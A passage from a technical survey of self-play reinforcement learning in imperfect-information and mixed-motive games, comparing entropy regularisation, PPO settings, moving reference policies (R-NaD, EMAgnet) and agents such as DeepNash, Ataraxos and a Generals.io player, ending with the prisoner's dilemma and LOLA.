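The entropy bonus pulls the row player towards 50% heads. The column player does better when the coins differ, so it responds to row's extra heads by showing tails more often, even though the bonus pulls column the other way. More training would not correct this, because the learning rule converges to these policies.

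Economists call such an end point a quantal response equilibrium. With a uniform reference, each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{u(a)/\alpha}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's payoff against the other player's policy. As *NashDreamer* notes, MMD with a fixed magnet is guaranteed to reach only this equilibrium, so its exploitability generally stays above zero. In a one-shot game with $d$ actions, neither player can gain more than $\alpha \ln d$ by deviating, because the entropy bonus is at most $\alpha \ln d$. For nine actions and $\alpha = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.11.

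Lowering $\alpha$ reduces this bias but slows convergence. In the modified game, halving a small $\alpha$ roughly halves the exploitability at the end point. In ordinary matching pennies, halving $\alpha$ makes convergence about four times slower, even with the best step size. A common compromise is annealing, or starting with a strong bonus and weakening it during training. Sokota and colleagues annealed both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ in small games and got results competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard family of exact solvers. CFR tracks how much better each action would have done at each decision and shifts play towards the actions that would have done better. An improved version, CFR+, still did best. The convergence theorem covers only a constant $\alpha$.

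### Seven algorithms in five games

Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks by self-play in two larger board games. MMD clearly beat PPO there, and PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with more training. But they tuned MMD's pull and step size while leaving PPO at the defaults of RLlib, a software library. Rudolph and colleagues list RLlib's default entropy coefficient as 0. The entropy bonus may therefore explain more of the gap than any other difference between the algorithms.

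Rudolph and colleagues tested this possibility on a much larger scale. Their hypothesis was that well-tuned policy gradient methods can match or beat algorithms designed specifically for games with hidden information. They used five two-player zero-sum games:

- In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players cannot see each other's marks. A player who tries an occupied square must choose another.
- In 3×3 Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a small board, again without seeing each other's pieces.
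- "Abrupt" versions of both games make a player who tries an occupied space lose the turn.
- In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns bidding on what all four dice show.

These games have between 6 million and 27 million decision situations, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, the game on which most earlier papers measured exact exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues argue that an agent does well in Leduc by learning a precise policy for a few situations that recur constantly. In a large game, an agent has to play well in situations it has never seen.

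Three of the seven algorithms, PPO, MMD and PPG, were general policy gradient methods. PPG is a variant of PPO with an extra training phase for its value estimates. The other four were NFSP, which adapts fictitious play; PSRO, which adapts double oracle; ESCHER, which adapts CFR; and R-NaD, which pulls the policy towards a reference that it periodically replaces.

In the first stage of the experiment, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of each algorithm in each game, with three random seeds per configuration. They made each configuration by multiplying most default settings by random powers of two, from one eighth to eight. In the second stage, they reran the five configurations with the lowest average exploitability from each set of 50, using ten new seeds for each. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 configurations probably scored well partly by luck. The first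 stage took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

PPO, MMD and PPG had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD came close to or matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

PSRO mostly failed. In the four board games, its median first-stage configuration ended with an exploitability of at least 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. To check whether its individual networks had trained too briefly, Rudolph and colleagues searched a range of training lengths 20 times as long. The results got worse, presumably because the fixed budget then allowed fewer networks. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex, which suits it unusually well because the first player has a winning strategy that requires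 no randomness.

In this study, MMD was the same PPO implementation with an added KL penalty on the size of the update. The two methods had nearly equal results, which suggests that PPO's own limits on the update were good enough at this scale. The results do not show that the methods are equivalent when researchers need a very precise equilibrium.

#### How far the ranking extends

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are closely related. They tested the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of newer variants exist. Their search may have missed better settings for the rival algorithms, and preliminary runs suggested all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

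The algorithms also differed in whether the players shared a network. PPO, MMD, PPG, R-NaD and ESCHER each trained one policy network to play both sides, while NFSP and PSRO trained separate networks for the two players. A shared network learns from both players' experience, which may explain part of PPO's lead over NFSP and PSRO, but it cannot explain the lead over R-NaD and ESCHER, which also shared one. The study is therefore evidence about PPO in self-play, where the opponent is a learning copy. It did not test two IPPO agents with separate networks.

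### Choosing the entropy coefficient

The policy gradient methods achieved their lowest average exploitability with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Rudolph and colleagues compared this range with the PPO defaults in seven widely used libraries, which run from 0 to 0.01. By this measure, anyone who keeps the default in a zero-sum game is using an entropy bonus at least five times too small.

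Because the search varied the settings independently, other settings are unlikely to explain the pattern. But the smallest entropy coefficient tested was 0.00625, so the study does not show how PPO would perform without a bonus.

Fan and Farina (2026) report the closest thing to a replication in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained IPPO, MAPPO, MMD and PPG by self-play in three of the same games and computed exploitability exactly. The table shows IPPO's average exploitability for four starting values of the entropy coefficient. The coefficient stayed constant for the first quarter of training and then fell gradually to half its starting value.

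| Starting entropy coefficient | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | **0.110** | **0.105** | **0.102** |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.115 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.182 |

Exploitability is lowest with an entropy bonus of 0.05 in all three games and rises when the bonus is weaker or stronger. This fits the matching-pennies calculations, in which too weak a bonus leaves the cycling largely undamped and too strong a bonus holds the policy away from equilibrium. Fan and Farina measured only where the policies ended up, so the experiment does not show that these were the causes. A weak bonus could also raise exploitability by letting useful actions become too rare.

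Fan and Farina's best entropy coefficient is at the bottom of the range that Rudolph and colleagues found. The two sets of coefficients are not strictly comparable, because Fan and Farina reduced theirs during training and used a different network and optimiser.

#### The clipping range against a learning opponent

Fan and Farina also varied the clipping range, ε. Theirs is one of the few studies to measure how ε affects exploitability when the opponent is learning. The ranges below are starting values, and each shrank to a quarter of its initial size by the end of training.

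| Starting ε | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| 0.05 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.116 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.152 | 0.138 |

The usual setting of 0.2 was the worst in every game. Reducing it to 0.05 lowered IPPO's exploitability by 22% to 42%, and reducing it to 0.02 brought no further improvement.

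All these agents had an entropy bonus, and the damping calculation predicts that smaller steps should help when there is one. It also predicts diminishing returns once the drift from each step is small compared with the bonus's pull. But smaller updates have other benefits, such as limiting the damage from a noisy batch. A sweep of ε with the bonus switched off would help separate these explanations. If the calculation is a good guide to PPO, small clipping ranges without the bonus should slow the cycling but not bring the final policy much closer to equilibrium.

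#### Critics and noisy advantages

Fan and Farina's results also support the finding that the policy gradient methods perform about equally when each uses its best entropy coefficient. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, exploitability was 0.103 for MAPPO, 0.105 for IPPO, 0.113 for MMD and 0.120 for PPG. MAPPO's centralised critic gave it a small lead over IPPO in the two board games, but IPPO did better in Liar's Dice.

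A different kind of centralised critic may help more. PPO's usual advantage estimate includes randomness from actions taken later in the game. Suppose the row player in matching pennies chooses first, and the column player then chooses without seeing row's coin. At equilibrium, showing heads has an advantage of 0, but the estimate from any one game can be +1 or −1, depending on column's coin. This noise tends to fade in a single-agent task as the policy settles on the best actions, but it persists in a game whose equilibrium is random, even with a perfect ordinary critic.

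Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, reduces this noise with a critic that receives all hidden information and estimates the value of every action. They report exploitability more than 15% below that of the tuned baselines. But when each method used its best entropy coefficient from their sweep, VRPO beat the best baseline by only 9%, 14% and 3% in the three games. Lowering IPPO's coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05 cut its exploitability by 41% to 51%, so a poorly chosen coefficient could easily hide a real difference between algorithms.

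#### How independent is the support?

IPPO scored better in this study than in Rudolph and colleagues' study, but some of the improvement may come from extra data. Fan and Farina trained on about 4.1 million games. A win in either board game takes at least five moves, so they used at least 20 million steps, twice the earlier budget.

The replication is also not fully independent, since Farina is an author of both papers. Fan and Farina compared policy gradient methods only with one another, so the ranking against NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD still rests mainly on the original study. McDonald and colleagues have already adopted that study's advice in their fighting game, where they trained one group of PPO agents with a large entropy coefficient that shrank over time and another with a fixed coefficient.

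### The exploitability that remains

An exploitability of 0.11 in Abrupt Dark Hex, where draws are impossible, means that a perfect attacker who played each side equally often would win about 55.5% of games. That is respectable for an agent that learned only from sampled games, but still far from equilibrium.

Tabular solvers can get closer to equilibrium. They store a separate policy for every decision situation and calculate exact payoffs from the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues ran several of them for 512 iterations. The table compares two of them with the best IPPO result from Fan and Farina's entropy sweep.

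| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| Discounted CFR, tabular | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| Fictitious play, tabular | 0.193 | 0.287 |

IPPO's exploitability is over 100 times that of discounted CFR in the first game and almost 300 times in the second. The gap could be twice as large, because the formula Rudolph and colleagues give for their solver program omits the division by two in the usual definition of exploitability. PPO is a poor way to find a precise equilibrium in a game small enough to solve, but tabular methods cannot replace it in a game like Street Fighter, which has far too many situations to list.

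The fictitious play results also help explain why NFSP performed poorly. Even with exact best responses and no neural networks, fictitious play was still highly exploitable after 512 iterations. NFSP has the same slow convergence, and it adds errors because it has to learn each response from sampled games.

### When most actions are bad

A uniform reference is least suitable when a game offers many actions that no sensible player would choose. At MMD's end point with $\alpha = 0.2$, an action that earns 1 less than the best is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, as likely to be chosen as the best one. With one good action and 100 of these bad ones, the agent would choose a bad one about 40% of the time.

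Maidment and colleagues tested PPO with an entropy bonus in a kind of game that *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* had introduced. To play rock, paper or scissors, an agent has to walk to the matching square on a grid before time runs out. An agent that reaches no square forfeits, which is penalised more heavily than losing. Most sequences of steps end in a forfeit, so a policy that moves at random usually forfeits.

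PPO with an annealed entropy bonus reached low exploitability in an ordinary version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. In the grid version, when the bonus decreased linearly, PPO learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps and improved only late in training. When the bonus fell quickly at first and then more slowly, exploitability stayed high throughout. These results are averages over 24 runs of the best configuration found for each schedule.

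The policies' paths during training suggest why annealing did not solve the problem. While the bonus was strong, it pushed the agents towards random steps and therefore forfeiting. By the time it was weak enough for them to reach the squares reliably, it was too weak to keep them mixing between rock, paper and scissors, and they settled into playing one move almost every time.

A wider search for the right entropy coefficient may not be enough in such games. The same family of experiments included a search over 14 coefficients from 0 to 32, each with and without annealing, but at every nonzero coefficient the bonus still pulls the policy equally towards all actions, however bad some of them are.

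## Moving reference policies and averaged weights

An entropy bonus damps the cycling between two learning opponents, but it also keeps them away from equilibrium. Training can reduce this bias by weakening the bonus over time, or by moving the reference policy so that it no longer pulls the agents towards bad actions. In all the experiments below, agents trained in self-play against current or recent copies of themselves.

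### Lowering the pull and the step size together

Annealing the entropy bonus can bring the cycling back unless the step size falls too. In matching pennies, an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$ stops the outward spiral only if the step size $\eta$ is below about $2\alpha$. Suppose training starts with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$ and then lowers only $\alpha$. The policies approach equilibrium at first, but they start to spiral outwards once $\alpha$ drops below about 0.05.

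In PPO, lowering the learning rate has a similar effect. An agent that anneals its entropy bonus to zero but keeps its learning rate constant might therefore start to cycle late in training, when its policy should be settling.

The pull must also weaken slowly enough, because the policies take longer to settle as it weakens. A schedule does not change the direction of the pull, so it does not solve the forfeiting problem in the grid version of rock-paper-scissors.

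### R-NaD and its periodic snapshots

The pull vanishes when a policy and its reference are the same. A reference placed exactly at the equilibrium would therefore damp the cycling without adding any bias. Nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, but training can approach it by updating the reference repeatedly. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, turned this idea into a method that later became known as regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). It changes player $i$'s reward to

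$$r_i - \alpha \ln\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \alpha \ln\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference policy and $-i$ stands for the opponent. A player loses reward for taking an action that it now plays more often than its reference does, and gains reward when its opponent does the same. Whatever one player loses the other gains, so the game stays zero-sum. Averaged over the player's own actions, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the reference, which is the same pull as in magnetic mirror descent.

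R-NaD then repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards using the current reference policies.
2. Train both players until their policies settle.
3. Make those policies the new references.

Perolat and colleagues prove that the settled policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. If $\pi^k$ is the pair of policies at the end of stage $k$ and $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium, then

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^* \| \pi_i^k) \;\le\; \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^* \| \pi_i^{k-1}) - \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^k \| \pi_i^{k-1})$$

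So each stage brings the policies closer to equilibrium by at least as much as the references moved. The proof assumes every stage finds its end point exactly, which a neural network trained on sampled games cannot do.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the method with matching pennies. Both players' reference policies start by showing heads 99.9% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The table shows this example with each stage solved exactly.

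| | Row's heads | Column's heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| After stage 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.63 |
| After stage 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| After stage 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |
| After stage 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.005 |

With a fixed reference, training would have stopped at the first stage. Near equilibrium, each stage divides the remaining distance, measured in log-odds, by about 5. A stronger pull of $\alpha = 1$ would make each stage settle faster but divide the distance by only 1.4. Researchers therefore have to tune both the strength of the pull and the time between resets. Zhang and Stella see this as a serious weakness, especially when the game's payoffs change during training.

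#### DeepNash

The 2022 paper used R-NaD to train DeepNash, an agent that plays Stratego without search. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and then tries to capture the other's flag.

DeepNash updates its policy with NeuRD rather than PPO, so its results are evidence about moving references but not about clipping. NeuRD's update does not shrink when an action becomes rare. DeepNash also blends each reference policy into the next instead of switching abruptly. Training removes very unlikely actions, because softmax gives every action some probability and the agent would otherwise make occasional blunders.

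DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and took third place in its rankings. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that these results overstate DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

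#### Choosing among equilibria

Some zero-sum games have many equilibria with the same value, and the reference policy influences which one training reaches. Leal (2026) tested this in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, using small games whose equilibria are all known. A uniform starting reference led to the most random equilibrium. When the reference started at a chosen equilibrium, training ended very close to it, and the probability that distinguishes the equilibria was off by an average of 0.007.

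When the reference policy stayed fixed away from every equilibrium, the final NashConv was 0.08 to 0.25. Step size also affected NashConv, which ended between 0.18 and 0.33 in two of the games with the default step but fell to 0.0002 or less with a step a quarter as large. Leal calculated the policy targets exactly, so these results show the effect of the reference without PPO's sampling noise.

All equilibria earn the same against a perfect opponent, but they can earn different amounts against a weaker one.

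### A reference that follows the policy

A snapshot stays still and then jumps. An exponential moving average instead moves a little after every update. If $\theta$ stands for the policy network's weights, the reference network's weights become

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \tau\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the current weights at each update, so it trails the policy by about 100 updates.

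Maidment and colleagues add such a reference to PPO in a method called EMAgnet. The agent maximises PPO's usual clipped objective minus

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The strength $\lambda$ stays constant. The only other change to PPO is the moving-average update after each epoch.

Averaging weights is a better substitute for averaging policies when the networks come from nearby points in one training run. If the logits change almost linearly with the weights between those points, averaging the weights roughly averages the logits. In matching pennies, logits that swing evenly around the equilibrium would then average out close to it. Small policy updates may help by keeping the averaged networks similar, although Maidment and colleagues did not test this.

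The direction of EMAgnet's KL penalty also lets it push a nearly abandoned action back up much harder than an entropy bonus can, at least until the reference's probability for that action has fallen too. Suppose the reference plays rock a third of the time, while the current policy plays it 0.1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. The gradient of EMAgnet's penalty on rock's logit is the gap between the two probabilities, about 0.33. An entropy bonus corresponds to the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ with a uniform reference, which gives a gradient of only about 0.006.

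#### Useless actions

With a uniform reference, part of the entropy bonus always rewards the policy for keeping some probability on useless actions such as forfeiting. A moving reference assigns less probability to forfeiting as the policy learns to avoid it, so the reference stops pulling the policy back towards forfeiting but still discourages it from settling on a single move.

Maidment and colleagues tested this in three small games: rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and Kuhn poker, which has three cards. Each game had a standard version, a version that added a forfeit action to every decision, and a version that used the grid, where most sequences of steps end in a forfeit.

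The comparison method was PPO with an entropy bonus that fell either linearly or by a power law, dropping quickly at first and then levelling off. For every method and game, the researchers tried 700 settings and ran the best one with 24 random seeds. The table shows average exploitability at the end of training.

| Game | Entropy bonus, linear | Entropy bonus, power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, reference policy |
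|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
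| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The rock-paper-scissors results fit the explanation about useless actions best. EMAgnet had no advantage in the standard game, but its reference policy was 41% less exploitable than the better entropy schedule when players could forfeit, and 51% less exploitable on the grid. It also learned much faster there, converging within 2 million steps.

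The pattern is less clear in the other two games. In Goofspiel, the reference policy's advantage was 77% in the standard version, 43% with forfeiting and 76% on the grid. In Kuhn poker, it was 41%, 59% and 27% respectively. So a moving reference must also help for other reasons, perhaps because it retains some strategies the agent played earlier in the cycle.

The comparison is less clean because EMAgnet changes the direction of the KL divergence as well as the reference, and the search allowed it to keep a small entropy bonus. EMAgnet's result in the table could also come from either of two policies, while PPO with an entropy bonus has only its latest one, and averaging PPO's weights might have improved it too. When only the latest policies are compared, EMAgnet still had the lower average in eight of the nine games, but on the rock-paper-scissors grid its 95% interval, 0.156 to 0.406, includes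 the linear schedule's average of 0.367.

### References that lag too far behind

A reference can also become too old. It then pulls the agent back towards a strategy that its opponent may already know how to beat. *GARIP* examines this problem by comparing a running average with a snapshot. The strength of the outdated pull is roughly

$$\lambda \times \text{lag} \times \text{policy change per update}$$

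By this estimate, smaller PPO updates should let an agent use an older reference safely, although *GARIP* varied only the other two factors.

A running average with $\tau = 0.01$ always lags by about 100 updates. A snapshot replaced every 200 updates has the same average lag, but its lag grows from 0 to almost 200 before each replacement. The experiment trained PPO agents with both kinds of reference in a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, a small two-player test environment. It then froze each agent and trained an attacker against it. An agent counted as collapsed if the attacker earned a positive return.

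There were 40 runs of each kind, with ten seeds at each of four pull strengths. None of the running-average agents collapsed, compared with 10 of the snapshot agents. Matching the greatest lag instead of the average lag removes most of the difference:

| Greatest lag, in updates | Collapsed with running average | Collapsed with snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 50% | 47% |
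| 800 | 75% | 55% |

A snapshot replaced every 100 updates is therefore just as safe in this test. Across all settings tried, 25.4% of running-average agents and 31.9% of snapshot agents collapsed, a difference that could be due to chance. The running average's advantage is that a commonly used setting happens to be safe. The snapshot version kept its pull constant and switched references abruptly, so the result does not apply directly to DeepNash.

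#### When a moving reference helps

*GARIP* repeated the comparison in four board games with eight seeds each. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker beat the frozen agent.

| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 25% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 93% |

Both moving references helped a great deal in Connect Four and Othello. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, the plain self-play agent was the hardest to exploit and won 59% of its games against the running-average agent. Attackers' win rates against the plain agent had fallen during training from 52% to 35% and then 28%, so there was little cycling for a reference to reduce. In Hex, no method learned to play robustly.

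The finding that a reference helps only in games where plain self-play cycles makes sense, but it depends heavily on Animal Shogi, the one game where plain self-play clearly improved. It still suggests a quick check that researchers could run before adding a reference, which is to attack several saved versions of a plain PPO agent and see whether it is already becoming harder to exploit.

### Ataraxos

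Ataraxos, the Stratego agent that Sokota and colleagues built, keeps a fixed reference and lowers both the pull and the size of its updates. The network that chooses its moves maximises

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(r, 0.8, 1.2)\hat{A}\big) - 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{old}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)$$

where $r$ is the probability ratio. The first term is PPO with the usual clipping range of 0.2. The second adds another penalty on movement away from the policy that collected the data. The third pulls towards a reference that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Both players use the same network, and each batch gets a single epoch. The system is therefore very close to self-play PPO with an entropy bonus.

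At training iteration $t$, the pull is $0.05/t^{0.3}$. It halves each time $t$ grows tenfold and ends at about 0.002 after roughly 42,000 iterations. The learning rate stays at 0.0001 for about the first 2,300 iterations, then falls to a twentieth of that. A separate network that arranges the pieces before the game uses a similar clipped objective with an annealed entropy bonus, but its learning rate is constant.

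Sokota and colleagues found that both schedules mattered in runs with three seeds. If the pull fell too slowly, the agent did not reach its full strength. If it fell too quickly, the agent improved rapidly at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. This fits the matching-pennies calculation, although the schedules may also have helped in other ways, since a lower learning rate reduces noise late in training.

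Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 in a match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player in history. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and took about 163 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

#### What search added

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. Another network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the agent simulates 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each. It uses the results to update its policy once more for that position, with penalties for deviating from the trained policy and from the random reference.

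Search raised the agent's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, a gap that on the usual scale corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. Removing the penalty for moving away from the trained policy lowered the rating to 1733, far below the version without search. The search then exploited quirks of the agent's own network that other opponents did not share. Limiting the policy change was therefore essential even for a single update during play.

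Niemeijer never played the main agent without search. But in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side, the network alone played three 50-game matches against top players and won all three, including one against Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. PPO-style training was thus enough to beat the best Barrage players. With search, the network beat Niemeijer by 31 to 14 with 5 draws. Counting draws as half, its score against him rose from 55% to 67%, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style.

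### The Generals.io agent

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler method. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory across a grid, seeing only the area near their own cells, and try to capture each other's general. The agent trained only against its current self, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It used no human games and no search.

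Its update is ordinary PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, one epoch per batch and an annealed entropy bonus. Straka and colleagues left out the extra KL penalty on policy changes and found that training stayed stable. They also tried replacing the entropy bonus with a pull towards several hand-designed policies, but saw no improvement.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy update | NeuRD | PPO clipping plus a KL penalty | PPO clipping |
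| Reference policy | Earlier policies | Random piece, then random move | Uniform |
| How training reduces the bias | Moves the reference | Weakens the pull | Weakens the pull |
| Search during play | No | Yes | No |

The entropy coefficient fell from 0.05 to about 0.006, and the learning rate from 0.0001 to about 0.00002. Three combinations of linear and power-law schedules gave similar results in one run each. Straka and colleagues suspect that the range of a schedule matters more than its shape. This doesn't contradict the Ataraxos tests, which measured the effect of training without annealing.

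Both large agents ended with much smaller coefficients than the 0.05 to 0.2 that worked best in the exploitability studies. The numbers are not directly comparable, because implementations scale advantages differently and the games in those studies are much smaller. Still, a coefficient that works well in a small benchmark may be a poor choice for the end of training in a large game.

The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public server. It also beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

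#### Playing with averaged weights

The agent that played these games used a moving average of its network's weights, with $\tau = 0.001$. Here the average did not affect training. In three large runs, Straka and colleagues compared the averaged weights with the latest weights from the same point in training by having them play each other.

The averaged version was weaker for the first few thousand iterations. After 1,000 iterations, the untrained starting weights still made up over a third of the average. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged version was stronger at every test point in every run, by an average of 65 Elo points (an expected score of about 59%). At the end of training, its lead was 32 points (about 55%).

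Ataraxos also plays with averaged weights. In three training runs, these performed at least as well as the latest weights, and their performance varied less from run to run. For the Generals.io agent, the advantage of averaging may have shrunk because the learning rate fell, which would leave less difference between recent policies to smooth out.

These two comparisons measured playing strength. EMAgnet measured exploitability and found that the averaged policy was significantly less exploitable than the latest one in four of the nine games. Weight averaging takes almost no extra compute and does not change PPO's update, so it is easy to add to IPPO. With separate networks, each agent could average its own weights.

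### Beating people and being hard to exploit

Wins against people do not measure exploitability, because a person may never find a policy's worst weakness. The match against Niemeijer was a tougher test than most. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned extra money for each win or draw. But 20 games are far fewer than a trained attacker would play. Such attackers have beaten superhuman Go programs.

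Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent were evaluated against people, other programs and earlier versions of themselves, so their exploitability is unknown. The weak pull at the end of training is a reason to measure it. Generals.io would be a practical place to start because Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million game turns per second on one graphics processor. Other researchers could train a similar agent, freeze it and attack it with PPO.

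## Mixed-motive games and contests between teams

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected return, so reaching any of them counts as success. When the players' interests partly overlap or there are more than two sides, different equilibria can give a player different returns. Independent learners may then converge without cycling to an outcome that is bad for all of them.

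### Equilibria of unequal value

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare pays 3 whatever the other hunter chooses, while stag pays 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are Nash equilibria, since neither hunter can gain by switching alone. NashConv is therefore zero at both, even though the stag equilibrium pays each hunter a third more.

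The starting policies determine which equilibrium independent learners reach. In the stag hunt, if the other hunter chooses stag with probability $q$, stag earns on average $4q - 3$ more than hare. Two policies that start at 50% stag therefore both move towards hare, while two that start above 75% both move towards stag. A smaller clipping range only makes them move more slowly in the same direction.

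Adding players causes similar problems even if the returns still sum to zero, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a third player makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two returns. An equilibrium policy is also no longer safe against several opponents, because they can change their policies together.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use a version in which both earn −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 0 and the cooperator −3. When the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the first player's average return is

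$$J_1 = -2 - p + 2q$$

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The gradient of player 1's expected payoff $J_1$ with respect to its probability of cooperating $p$ is −1 whatever the other player does, so an agent that treats the other's policy as fixed always learns to defect.

Suppose both players start by cooperating 50% of the time, which gives each an expected payoff of −1.5. With a clipping range of 0.2, one update can lower each player's cooperation rate to 40%. Each would gain 0.1 if the other's policy stayed the same, but the other's change lowers its payoff by 0.2, so both end up with −1.6. With a clipping range of 0.1, both end up with −1.55. The loss per update is smaller, but the updates continue until both players always defect and get −2.

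An entropy bonus does not help much either. With a coefficient of 0.2 in the game's payoff units, the players would settle at about 0.7% cooperation.

#### Repeating the game

If the same players meet repeatedly, a policy can respond to the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 per round, and neither can gain by defecting if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5. But it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect.

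The gradient favours cooperation only if the opponent already rewards it. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $x$ after the agent cooperates and $y$ after it defects, while the agent ignores the opponent's moves. Cooperating costs the agent 1 now and earns it an average of $2(x-y)$ in the next round, so its gradient has the same sign as

$$-1 + 2\gamma(x-y)$$

At $\gamma = 0.96$, the setting Foerster and colleagues used, cooperating increases the agent's return only if $x$ exceeds $y$ by more than 0.52. The difference is usually much smaller for newly initialised policies, so the agent starts learning to defect. The opponent's gradient also lowers both $x$ and $y$, because each act of cooperation reduces its reward by 1 and an agent that ignores its moves does not reciprocate. The expression does not contain the step size, so taking smaller steps cannot change the direction of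 the update.

### Learners that anticipate the opponent's update

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, drops the assumption that the opponent stays fixed. A LOLA agent maximises the return it would earn after the opponent's next gradient step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two agents' policy parameters and $\eta$ is the opponent's learning rate, the first agent follows

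$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 \;+\; \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second measures how the agent's policy changes the opponent's next learning step, and how much that change affects the agent's return.

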